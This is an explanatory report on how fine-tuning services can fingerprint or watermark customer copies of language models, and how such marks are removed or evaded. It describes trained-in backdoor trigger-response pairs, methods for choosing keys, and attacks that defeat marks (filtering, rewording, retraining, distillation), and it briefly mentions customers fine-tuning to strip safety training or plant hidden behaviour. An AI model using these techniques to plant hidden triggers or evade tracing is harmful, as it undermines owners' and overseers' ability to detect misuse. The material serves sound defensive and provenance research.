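# Fingerprints and watermarks in models customised by fine-tuning services, and how they are removed or evaded

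## Fine-tuning services and the marks a model can carry

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model that has already gone through its main training. A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them to improve the model's answers. The base model, which the customer starts from, has learned general language from an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again using a much smaller set of examples, so that the model writes in a law firm's house style, for example, or sorts a retailer's complaints into the right categories.

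Many companies have training data but lack the hardware to train a model on it. A fine-tuning service lets them upload the data and runs the training on the provider's hardware. The result is a customer copy, a model that differs slightly from the base model and from every other customer's copy. Some copies are leaked or misused, as when an employee posts one online, a buyer resells one against the terms, or a fraudster runs one behind a website under another name. To recognise such a copy and work out whose it was, the provider can put an identifying signal, called a mark, into the model.

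### From uploaded data to finished copy

*Text & Vision Fine-tuning*, a guide from the French model developer Mistral AI, describes a typical job. The customer writes the examples as short conversations, one per line of a text file, each pairing a user's message with the answer the model should give. The customer then uploads the file and chooses a base model and a couple of settings. The service checks that the file is valid, and training starts. The software runs the model on each example, measures how far its prediction is from the desired answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Only the answers are measured, not the user's messages. When training ends, the customer gets a name for the new model and can send queries to it.

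The customer sees very little of what happens between uploading the training data and receiving the model's name. The provider could therefore mark the model by adding a few training examples of its own or by editing the weights after the run.

Services often leave the base model's weights alone and train an adapter instead, a small set of added weights that holds the effect of the fine-tuning. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Take one of the model's weight matrices, W, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, but A and B together hold only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The 16 is the rank, r. The customised model then uses

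W_merged = W + (α / r) · BA

where α is a fixed scaling factor. Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind a fine-tuning service called Tinker, gives this formula for folding an adapter permanently into its base. After that the customer has one ordinary model and no separate adapter file.

Adapters are often just a few hundred megabytes, according to Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025). A sample listing in Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker checkpoint* shows one of 102 MB, or 306 MB when saved with the extra data needed to resume training. However, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LoRA models often do worse than fully fine-tuned ones, though Thinking Machines Lab says its version of LoRA can match them.

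### What the provider hands over

Some services give the customer access only to a hosted copy of the model. Others provide an adapter for a base model that anyone can download. A few deliver the full weights of a model that is otherwise private.

Customers who fine-tune Gemini, Google's closed model, get access to the tuned model but not its weights. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a finished job returns a model name and an endpoint, the address that answers queries. Amazon does much the same with its Nova models. According to AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model*, the tuned copy must be in storage that Amazon manages, and the customer imports it from there into Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* describes a second way to run one, also inside Amazon's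 cloud. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* shows that Bedrock's customers can also fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, so the company that runs the service does not always own the base model.

OpenAI has long run a hosted service of this type and is now closing it. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not queried a tuned copy in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new self-serve job. Existing copies will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Copies built on GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o will shut down on 14 January 2027. In *Deprecations*, an earlier edition of the same schedule, OpenAI had already set 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

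Tinker, by contrast, trains adapters on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export the trained adapter for use elsewhere, either on its own or merged into its base model. The owner of a training run can also publish a copy within Tinker for other users to load.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) limits which weights customers can export. The company may let them download "Available Weights", meaning the weights of certain open models it specifies and any changes the customer has made to them. This permission doesn't cover the company's own models unless it agrees otherwise in writing. When a customer fine-tunes one of those models, the company still owns the base model but doesn't claim ownership of the customer's changes. A departing customer normally has 30 days to export stored weights,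 unless the company ended the contract over a breach.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026, with full weights open to download, and offered it for fine-tuning on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers weights that the company releases and any modified version of them. It bars users from acting to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures implemented in the Model Materials". Those measures could well include a mark, but the sentence goes on to mention prohibited conduct and content, so a customer could argue that it bans removal only for those purposes. A provider that wants its contract to protect marks would do better to name them.

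Together AI, a cloud service for open models, lets customers host the finished copy with it or download the copy, and after a LoRA job they can choose between the adapter and a merged model. Google is just as permissive when the base model is open. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Llama, Qwen, Gemma and others; the finished weights are saved to the customer's own storage, and the customer may deploy them elsewhere. Some of these jobs train every weight, not just an adapter. Either way, the base is public, so a customer can compare the copy with the original, and any mark has to be hidden among the changes that fine-tuning made.

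Deals that involve private weights are made under private contracts, and Mistral AI is the nearest public example. Its *Mistral Forge* offers companies models trained on their internal documents and run on their own infrastructure. Mistral's *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control* promises deployment on a customer's premises or even on a single device. A model that runs entirely on a customer's device has its weights there too, although Mistral does not state on either page who owns them.

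*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model, miqu-1-70b, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later confirmed that it was an internal model that the company had given to an early-access partner, and that one of the partner's employees had leaked it. If a company supplies a model to several partners, a different mark in each copy can show which partner received the leaked one.

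Like OpenAI, Mistral and Databricks are pulling back from fine-tuning services. Mistral now labels the self-serve fine-tuning described above as deprecated, and Databricks' *Foundation Model Fine-tuning (deprecated)* gave 14 August 2026 as the removal date for its managed service. Google and Amazon still tune closed models, so hosted-only delivery will not disappear soon. Marks still matter most for exported copies, because the weights of a hosted copy can leak only through the provider's own systems and the provider can switch the copy off.

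### Fingerprints, watermarks and inherited traits

A fingerprint is a set of secret questions (keys), each paired with an answer (response) that the provider has trained the model to give. Suppose the provider trains one customer's copy to answer "What does the heron keep in the third drawer?" with "eleven brass buttons". A model without this training is very unlikely to give that answer. If a suspect chatbot does, the provider looks up the pair in its records to find the customer's name.

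A watermark is a statistical bias in the model's output that its owner can measure with a secret. For example, a secret rule might split the vocabulary into two halves afresh at every word, with the model slightly favouring one half. In 400 words of unmarked text, about 200 will come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of 10. A marked copy that picks the favoured half 60% of the time will produce about 240. That is four standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in roughly one in 30,000 unmarked texts. A reader without the rule sees ordinary prose. In an exported copy, the bias has to come from the weights themselves, because the export doesn't include the provider's serving software.

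An intrinsic fingerprint is a trait that the model already has, so the provider doesn't need to change the model. Suppose a base model, asked for a random number between 1 and 100, answers 42 seven times out of ten. A suspect model that shares this tendency and dozens of others like it probably descends from that base. Traits in the weights can also serve as fingerprints. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes statistics for each layer's attention matrices and checks whether they correlate between two models. Every customer's fine-tuned copy inherits the base model's traits, so a fine-tuning service can use them to identify the base but not the customer.

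Researchers do not agree on what "fingerprint" and "watermark" mean. Liu and colleagues point out that one paper calls trained-in triggers and responses "instructional fingerprinting" while another calls the same mechanism "backdoor watermarking". They reserve "fingerprint" for traits a model already has. Xu and colleagues instead use "model fingerprinting" for anything that identifies the model itself, whether or not its developer put it there.

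| Mechanism | Xu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint: secret pairs trained into the model | Invasive fingerprint | Watermark |
| Watermark: measurable bias in the output | Text watermark | Watermark |
| Intrinsic fingerprint: a trait already present | Intrinsic fingerprint | Fingerprint |

The checks a provider can run depend on its access to the suspect model. In a black-box check, the provider can only send queries and read the answers, which is enough for the heron question. This is the usual position when the suspect is someone else's chatbot. In a white-box check, the provider has the model's weights, which it needs to compare attention matrices. This is the case when the model is a file posted on a public site. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box case, where the host exposes limited internal information.

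### What a good mark must do

A provider choosing a mark has six demands to meet.

- The mark must work. When the provider checks a marked copy, the signal appears.
- It must be unique. Unmarked models and other customers' copies should not show it, and a fingerprint should not go off in ordinary use.
- It must do no harm. Harmlessness is the degree to which the model keeps its ordinary abilities after marking.
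- It must persist. For fingerprints, persistence is the share that still work after the model has trained on other data, which a customer may do for perfectly honest reasons.
- It must be hard to notice, since anyone who can spot a mark can try to block it or train it away.
- It must scale to many copies, each with a mark of its own.

Xu and colleagues list the first five as effectiveness, reliability, harmlessness, robustness and stealthiness. Their definition of robustness includes persistence, but also covers pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging with other models, and changes to how a host samples answers. They don't list scale, perhaps because this literature typically considers a developer with one model to protect, whereas a fine-tuning service may have thousands.

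Uniqueness is much harder to achieve with many customers. If a check has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching any given customer, running it against 10,000 customers gives about a 1% chance of accusing at least one innocent party. Checking more customers also takes more queries. With ten keys per customer, a full black-box search takes 100,000 queries, and the host may become suspicious of so many strange questions.

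The more persistent a fingerprint is, the harder it is to keep harmless. A provider can make one more persistent by training on it for longer or adding more pairs, but either change moves the weights further from the values set by the customer's data. Watermarks involve a similar trade-off. Reducing the lean in the example above from 60% to 55% harms the text less, but the owner then needs 1,600 words instead of 400 for the same confidence.

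Choosing a key involves a trade-off between uniqueness and concealment. A string of random characters is a safe key because ordinary users will never type it, and training on the customer's own data will hardly affect the model's response to it. However, a host can filter it out because it looks nothing like a real user's query. A natural question passes the filter, but real users may ask something similar, and the customer's later training may overwrite the answer.

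If each customer gets different keys, two customers may find the marks by asking their copies the same questions and looking for where the answers differ. Giving everyone the same keys would prevent this, but the provider could then no longer tell which customer had leaked a copy.

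## Which threats are realistic for which kind of service

Whether those trade-offs are worth making depends on who might misuse a copy and what access they have. An employee with the full weights of a private model can post them online within hours, but a customer who can only query a hosted copy doesn't have the weights to post.

### Customers who resell or republish a copy

The clearest case is miqu-1-70b, a private Mistral model that an employee of an early customer put online. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that users soon suspected the model was Mistral's, partly because it took prompts in Mistral's format. Mensch, the CEO, confirmed that the file was a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 for a few selected customers. Quantising a model means rounding its weights so that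 it can run on a smaller computer.

Mensch did not explain what kind of watermark it was, or whether it identified the customer that had leaked the file. Mistral could have found that out in other ways, for example from the customer. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user asked whether the leaker had quantised the model to remove the watermark. Another replied that Mistral had already quantised it before giving it to partners. A third said people had since converted the file back to 16-bit weights several times. A watermark can help identify the source of a leak, but it can't remove copies already in circulation.

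A customer with the full weights of a private model can retrain it, merge it with others or sell it, and such a model is hard to buy elsewhere. A separate mark for each customer is most useful in this case.

When a service trains an adapter for a public base model, the customer already has the training data and anyone can download the base. A customer who wants an unmarked copy can therefore run the same job on rented hardware or with a competing service. The provider also has little to lose, since it contributed computing time rather than a secret model. The customer has the most at stake, because one of its employees might steal the adapter, and that employee may not have the training data needed to make another. A provider could reasonably sell marking to such customers as protection against theft.

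A customer of a hosted-only service can resell access by putting its own website in front of the provider's copy of the model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies of hosted models, calls this an intermediated deployment. The reseller can edit the queries and answers that pass through, but every query still reaches the provider's servers under the customer's account. The provider would therefore probably detect the resale from unusual traffic in its logs sooner than from a fingerprint or watermark.

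### Customers who break licence terms

A customer can also break the terms without passing the copy on, by leaving out a required credit or using the model in a product that the licence excludes. The Llama3-V dispute shows what evidence in such a case can look like, although it did not involve a fine-tuning service.

On 29 May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that handles both images and text, and claimed that training one like it cost only $500. A user called pzc163 pointed out on Hugging Face that the model's structure and configuration file matched those of a Chinese open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, apart from some variable names. Llama3-V even had the special tokens that the Chinese team had invented for its own model. The Chinese team investigated and replied in the same thread that it could run the Llama3-V weights with its own code after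 changing the parameter names.

The team had also trained its model to read a rare ancient script, using unpublished scans of bamboo strips. It gave about 1,000 of these scans to several models built on Llama 3. Llama3-V and the Chinese model gave exactly the same answer 87% of the time, while no other pair of models ever agreed. The Chinese model made 236 errors and Llama3-V made 194, with 182 on the same images. If their errors had been independent, they would have overlapped on about 46 images. Some images are harder than others, so any two models would share more errors than that, but it is hard to see how an unrelated model could read the script at all.

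TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reported that two of the three authors apologised within a week and withdrew the model. They said the third author had written the code and that they had failed to check whether it was original. They had first conceded only that the architecture was "very similar", according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*.

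The ability to read the bamboo script worked as a mark, though nobody had planted it as one, because the training data were private and the skill was so rare. Many customised models will have a similar trait by accident, such as knowledge of a company's internal product codes. The customer can test for this trait better than the provider can, because the customer knows what is unusual in its own data.

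A fine-tuning service was involved in a dispute over Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Cursor launched the model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. In *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, cozypet quotes a clause in Kimi's licence that seemed to apply, which requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5.

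Cursor's use of Moonshot's model for Composer 2 looked like a breach until Moonshot congratulated Cursor. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot explained that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI's training and hosting platform, under an authorised commercial partnership. A mark in the base model could have proved where Composer 2 came from, but the accusation of a breach would still have been wrong. Whether a use is allowed depends on the contract, which may be private.

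### Thieves who break into the provider

Fireworks AI suffered two break-ins in October 2026. It runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, so the break-ins show what a thief can reach inside a fine-tuning service.

On 6 October Fireworks found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. Its first bulletin reported access to passwords and keys that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) notes that the company at that point had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or training data. On 9 November Fireworks disclosed that, for a limited set of accounts, the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

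The other break-in came through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On 24 October the intruder used this route to reach the development machines and ran an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal cites a person familiar with the matter who said the intruder took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

"Incomplete models" could mean that the thieves got only some of a model's files, or that they got models still in training. In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 杨 (2026) translates the phrase as unfinished model weights, which suggests the models were still in training. If a provider adds its mark at the end of the training run, a copy stolen halfway through has none. If a thief has only some of the files, the model may not run, and the provider could then recognise it only by comparing weights.

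The thieves were probably after access to the models, not the weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice called LLMjacking. In other cases of this kind, investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A thief with a stolen password queries the genuine copy on the provider's own machines, so a mark can't help, but spending limits and quick cancellation of passwords can.

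If someone steals a finished copy, its mark identifies the customer it was made for, not the thief. When a copy with a retailer's mark turns up on a public site, the retailer may have leaked it or someone may have stolen it from the provider's storage, and the fingerprint is the same in both cases. A provider could tell them apart by adding another mark when the customer downloads the copy. Without that step, a provider that has had a break-in should be slow to accuse its customers.

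### People who train another model on a copy's answers

Someone who can query a copy can train a different model on its answers. This requires no access to the original weights and gives them complete control over the new ones. The new model imitates the copy's behaviour and often costs much less to make than the original. A hosted-only customer could get round the restriction on exports by paying for a tuned version of a closed model, saving its answers and training an open model on them.

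A fingerprint will almost certainly not carry over to a new model trained on the original's answers. Someone who collects 100,000 answers to ordinary questions is very unlikely to ask the fingerprint's secret question, such as what the heron keeps in the third drawer. A watermark has a better chance, because its slight bias is present in every answer. *SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes watermarking as a practical remedy for this kind of copying, in which the provider looks for its own pattern in the new model's text. If the provider hosts the original model, it can add the bias while serving answers, without changing the weights.

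No provider can rule this threat out while it sells answers. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, put a number on the exposure. For an idealised learner, the number of answers N that is enough to imitate a model is

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the family of models the learner chooses from, ε is the average squared error it will accept, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error takes four times as many answers. The result assumes that the learner's family includes the original model and that it can find the best fit, so it doesn't give a usable limit for a real language model. It does explain why a limit on queries raises the cost of copying without preventing it.

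### Providers who falsely claim a model

The provider can also be dishonest. It has the base model, the customer's data, every version of the customised model and the only record of the secret keys. It could claim a rival's model as its own to demand licence fees, or blame a customer for a leak from its own servers.

A fingerprint alone is poor evidence that a provider owns a model, because the provider can invent it afterwards. It could ask a rival's model thousands of odd questions, pick out the strangest answers and falsely record those question-and-answer pairs as ones it had planted. Chain & Hash, a fingerprinting method, makes such claims harder by choosing its responses with a cryptographic calculation. A provider can also deposit a dated, sealed record of its keys with a third party before it delivers the copy of the model.

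A provider or reseller may also lie about which model it is running. Zhou and colleagues note that a reseller's customer can't verify which model it is getting without extra mechanisms. They also found that customers need a provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. However, a customer can gain some independent evidence by placing its own marks in its training data.

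| Adversary | Hosted copy only | Adapter for a public base | Full weights of a private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who resells or republishes | Can resell access but not weights; logs help more than a mark | Can retrain an unmarked copy; a mark catches the careless, or a dishonest employee | Can pass on the whole model; a mark for each customer helps most here |
| Customer who breaks licence terms | Provider can see the traffic and switch the copy off | Traits of the base show where the copy came from; a mark adds the customer's name | A mark can expose hidden use; only the contract shows whether it was allowed |
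| Thief who breaks into the provider | May steal access or weights; a mark helps only with weights | Main loss is the customer's adapter and data; a mark can identify the adapter | Can take the private model too; a mark identifies the copy but not the thief |
| Person who trains on the answers | Provider can watermark answers as it serves them | Any watermark must be in the weights | Any watermark must be in the weights |
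| Provider who makes a false claim | Provider holds nearly all the evidence; the customer needs marks of its own | Customer can compare its copy with the public base | Customer can keep its copy as evidence but has no original to compare |

### How well the usual research assumptions fit

Research on fingerprints usually concentrates on one opponent, a dishonest host. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the host has the marked model's weights and can study or change them offline. The host knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the random choices that produced the keys, and it can't run another model of the same quality. The owner can only send queries. Nine of the ten methods tested failed almost completely against such a host.

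These assumptions suit a customer who has received private weights and runs them behind a website, but not a customer of a hosted-only service, who never has the weights. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, the fine-tuning customer can only upload training data, and typically aims to remove the model's safety training or plant a hidden behaviour. A hosted-only provider that picks a mark for its resistance to dishonest hosts may be sacrificing quality to prevent something its customers can't do. It still needs to consider thieves, who may obtain the weights.

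An attacker may know less or more than the secrecy assumption implies. An employee who uploads a model out of enthusiasm may not know that marks exist, in which case even a fragile mark could identify that copy. A thief inside the provider's systems may find the list of keys stored with the models. The Fireworks intruder reached stored customer passwords in the first break-in, and a provider that stored its fingerprint records in a similar place could lose those too. Keeping the records on a separate system with separate staff access would be safer. Keys also become less secret with use, because a host that logs its queries has a record of every key the owner has tried. Customers who compare their copies may discover keys as well.

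The assumption about rival models is sensible. A host with an equally good model could disturb most fingerprints by using it to reword every answer, but it would have had no reason to steal the marked model. This reasoning fails for an adapter on a public base. The customer can train an equivalent copy from its own data, and a thief without the data still has the base, which is about as good as the customised model on questions outside the customer's speciality. Keys about the customer's own subject are therefore harder to avoid than keys about an unrelated one, such as herons. Even for private models, the assumption weakens over time as free models catch up, and Mensch was already calling miqu an old model when it leaked.

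Nasery and colleagues cite miqu and Llama3-V as reasons for their work, but neither case closely resembles their scenario. In both, somebody posted the weights publicly for anyone to download and examine. Nasery and colleagues credit black-box testing with the withdrawal of Llama3-V, and the bamboo images did test the model's answers, but people had already found matching code and configuration files without querying the model. A hidden copy behind a website is harder to discover, so public cases probably understate how common such copies are. Still, a provider should plan for publicly posted weights, which allow a white-box check, as well as for hostile hosts.

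### Alternatives to marking

The simplest alternative is for the provider to keep the weights in house. Cheng and colleagues point out that customers must then send the provider confidential data and accept that the provider can change the model without asking. Banks, hospitals and governments often won't agree to that. Fortanix's *How model owners can deploy closed weight models without fearing IP theft* gives the example of a large financial institution that wanted a proprietary model inside its own private cloud in 2023, to meet regulations and protect transaction data. Fortanix sells security products for this market, so it has an interest in stressing the demand, but Mistral's offer to deploy models on customers' premises suggests that the demand exists. Keeping the weights in house also protects them only as well as the provider's own security does, as Fireworks' customers found out.

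Every provider has contracts, which cost little and can forbid resale, require credit and allow audits. Breaches are hard to notice, but a mark can help reveal them, and the contract gives the mark some legal weight. Cheng and colleagues combine the two in a scheme that backs fingerprint checks with collateral, a deposit that a host can lose. They call this "next-day security" because it punishes misuse afterwards rather than blocking it.

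The deposit needed depends on how reliable the mark is. If cheating earns a host $10,000 and a check catches one cheat in five, the deposit has to exceed $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the host learns to hide the mark and the checks catch only one cheat in fifty, the deposit has to exceed $500,000, which few customers would hand over to rent a model.

Access logs record who downloaded a copy and when. They can be used to answer the question raised by the miqu leak, as long as only one customer received that file. They are less useful against a thief who logs in with a genuine password. In the Fireworks breach, an attacker used the company's valid credentials to read driver's licence data that Uber had stored for it, and David notes that Uber's alerts never went off. Logs can also be slow to interpret. Notion's *Security incident involving a third-party AI vendor* (2026)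 shows that Fireworks first told Notion, a maker of workplace software, about a small set of test data on 2 November. Fireworks warned of possible customer data on 6 November and confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, a month after the first break-in.

Unlike a developer with a single model, a fine-tuning service produces a different copy from each customer's data, so it can also archive every copy it delivers and compare a leaked file with the archive. An exact match identifies the copy. If someone has trained the file further, the closest archived copy is still a strong lead. Archiving doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce its quality. It works less well when the suspect is a chatbot whose weights the provider can't see, or when several customers have received the same model. It fails if the provider has promised to delete the customer's copy after delivery. A planted mark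 adds most in these cases.

A provider might also try to build a licence check into the model's software, so that the model answers only when it receives a valid permit. Cheng and colleagues show that a simple check fails because anyone who has the files can find the line of code that performs it and delete it. They prove that a secure version could exist if indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of program scrambling, worked for such models, but nobody can yet run a large language model that way.

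Hardware can already do part of this job. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The provider ships the weights encrypted. When the customer starts the model, the customer's machine requests a one-time challenge from a key server. The processor returns a signed statement of the hardware and software it is running, tied to that challenge so that an old statement can't be reused. The server checks that the signatures are valid and haven't been revoked. If everything meets the provider's conditions, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that running program can open. The provider can withdraw permission later.

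This prevents the most likely kind of leak, since an employee who copies the encrypted files gets nothing useful. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration is an ordinary Python program with made-up hardware statements and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests don't check a real graphics chip. If an attacker extracts the signing key from a chip, the server can't distinguish the attacker's statements from genuine ones, and researchers have already carried out physical attacks on chips of this type. The hardware also doesn't stop anyone from training a new model on the answers.

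Hardware binding makes most sense for private weights on a customer's premises, with a mark inside the encrypted model in case the binding fails. It would hardly be worth the trouble for an adapter on a public base model, because the customer can train the adapter again elsewhere.

### Whether any service marks its customers' copies

No current fine-tuning service appears to state publicly that it marks customer copies. The closest statement from a provider is Mensch's description of miqu as "watermarked", which concerns early-access copies from 2024. Researchers have published designs for marking each customer's copy, though these are still far from being products. For example, *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a separate key for each user of a model that runs on the user's own device, so that the owner can trace a leaked copy.

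Services that don't mention marking their copies may still do it, and may keep quiet so that customers don't look for the marks. Mistral mentioned its watermark only after a leak. But many services deliver adapters for public models, where they have little of their own to protect, and they may have decided that marking isn't worth the risk of degrading a paying customer's model.

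## Training secret questions and answers into a model

A provider that decides to mark its copies will probably start with a fingerprint. It needs only ordinary training to plant one and an ordinary chat window to check it. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the keys, the secret questions.
2. Choose a response for each key.
3. Train the model on the pairs until it gives the right responses.
4. Check that the model still does everything else as well as before.

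### What the training minimises

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Fingerprint training raises the probability of the response's tokens when the text before them is the key. For n pairs of keys x and responses y, it minimises the loss

L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,<ₜ ; θ)

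where θ stands for the model's weights, i counts the pairs, t counts the tokens in a response, and yᵢ,<ₜ means the response tokens that come before token t.

If an unmarked model gives "eleven" a one in 1,000 chance of being the first word of its answer to the heron question, that token adds 6.9 to the loss. Once training has raised the chance to 95%, the token adds only 0.05. If "brass" and "buttons" also reach 95%, the model gives the full response 86% of the time when the host samples tokens at random, and every time when the host always picks the most likely token.

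Fine-tuning services already use this loss for their customers' examples, so a provider needs no special software. But the loss doesn't penalise changes to the model's other answers. Training can also reduce it by making "eleven" more likely after every question about birds, or after every question of any kind. Much of the research on fingerprints is about preventing this.

### From image backdoors to chatbots

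The method grew out of a security flaw called a backdoor. A backdoor in an image classifier is a set of pictures that someone has trained the classifier to label wrongly. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used backdoors as watermarks for companies that train models for customers and worry that the customers will pass the models on. They collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label (such as "automobile") and added two to every batch of ordinary training photos.

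The marked classifier gave all 100 images their planned labels. An unmarked one, choosing from the same ten labels, matched the planned labels for 7% of them. A finished model with the marks added was 93.65% accurate on ordinary photos, against 93.42% for a model with no marks. An abstract image has no correct label, so the classifier had nothing to unlearn. Adi and colleagues also warned that adding too many of these marks would lower a model's accuracy.

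In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Jiashu Xu and colleagues adapted backdoors to models that write text. They trained a model to answer ten different keys with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each key was a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". They added five ordinary instructions per key to stop the model from producing nonsense. Training on these 60 examples took less than a minute on one graphics chip for a model with 13 billion weights.

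The team fingerprinted 11 models and then fine-tuned them on public datasets, as a customer might, to produce 51 descendants. The paper's best-known result, that every fingerprint survived, holds only for a version of the method that needs the suspect model's weights. In that version, the owner changes the model's embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, and keeps a small extra adapter secret. To check a suspect, the owner attaches the adapter to the suspect's embeddings. In a simpler version that works through a chat window, ten of the 11 models kept only 32% to 44% of their fingerprints on average, and their ordinary abilities suffered.

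Jiashu Xu's team improved the chat-window version with two changes. First, they limited the loss to the response, as in the formula above. They had been training the model to predict the whole text, including the jumble in the key, but learning to predict random characters is useless and disturbs the weights. Second, they put the jumble inside a normal-looking conversation in which a user asks an assistant to decrypt a message. The loss at the start of training was then about 1, whereas before it was often above 3. The model therefore had much less to learn, since it already gave a typical token a probability of about 37%, up from about 5% or less. In a smaller test after these changes, 11 of 12 descendants kept every fingerprint.

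Ten keys with one shared response can show that a suspect model descends from a publisher's model. But a fine-tuning service also needs to tell its customers' copies apart, and every copy would give the same response. Anyone who had seen that response once could also block it.

### Strange keys and natural keys

A jumbled key is easy to train in because, as with an abstract image, the model does not strongly predict any particular response to it. Every model's vocabulary also contains tokens that rarely appeared in its training data, so the model has learned few associations with them. *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took the idea further by using a string of 11 to 15 of these tokens as the key and five more as the response.

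All four models the researchers tested learned the pair, with little effect on their scores on two standard tests. When the researchers drew the tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, two of the four models never learned it. So a random string isn't always easy to teach, and it helps to use tokens the model has barely been trained on.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows their method can search for the key more easily. They treat about 2% of tokens as under-trained, which is roughly 640 of the 32,000 in Llama 2's vocabulary. But there are still about 7 × 10³⁰ possible sequences of 11 such tokens, so guessing the key is impractical. The greater danger is that a host will filter such keys out. *ForgetMark* (2026) notes that a filter can catch rare tokens by measuring how surprising a text is.

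A natural sentence gets past such a filter. However, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that when the responses are random, natural keys harm the model more than random keys do. Suppose the key is "The best place to keep fresh basil is in a" and the response is "trombone". The model already gives "glass" or "jar" a high probability, and training has to override this. Because the model handles similar sentences in similar ways, the damage can spread to questions about parsley. One such pair may do no visible harm, but training on a thousand of them teaches the model many falsehoods about ordinary subjects.

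### Perinucleus sampling

Nasery and colleagues' solution is to keep the natural key and choose a response that the model already finds plausible, though not one it would normally give. They call this Perinucleus sampling. The name comes from nucleus sampling, a common way of generating text in which the model picks only from its likeliest tokens, the "nucleus". A Perinucleus response lies just outside it. To find one, the provider:

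1. gives the key to the model before marking it, and reads off the probability of every possible next token;
2. ranks the tokens from most to least likely;
3. skips the tokens at the top that together make up 80% of the probability;
4. picks one of the next three at random.

Suppose the key is "On Sunday my grandmother baked a", and the model's probabilities are as follows. The numbers are invented.

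| Next token | Probability | Running total | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 46% | 46% | Skipped |
| pie | 17% | 63% | Skipped |
| loaf | 11% | 74% | Skipped |
| batch | 8% | 82% | Skipped |
| tray | 5% | 87% | Candidate |
| lemon | 3% | 90% | Candidate |
| dozen | 2% | 92% | Candidate |
| ham | 1% | 93% | Ignored |
| all others | 7% | 100% | Ignored |

The provider samples the word "lemon" and trains the model to continue the sentence with it. For a longer response, the provider can let the model generate the rest of the phrase and record the result, which might be "lemon tart for the neighbours".

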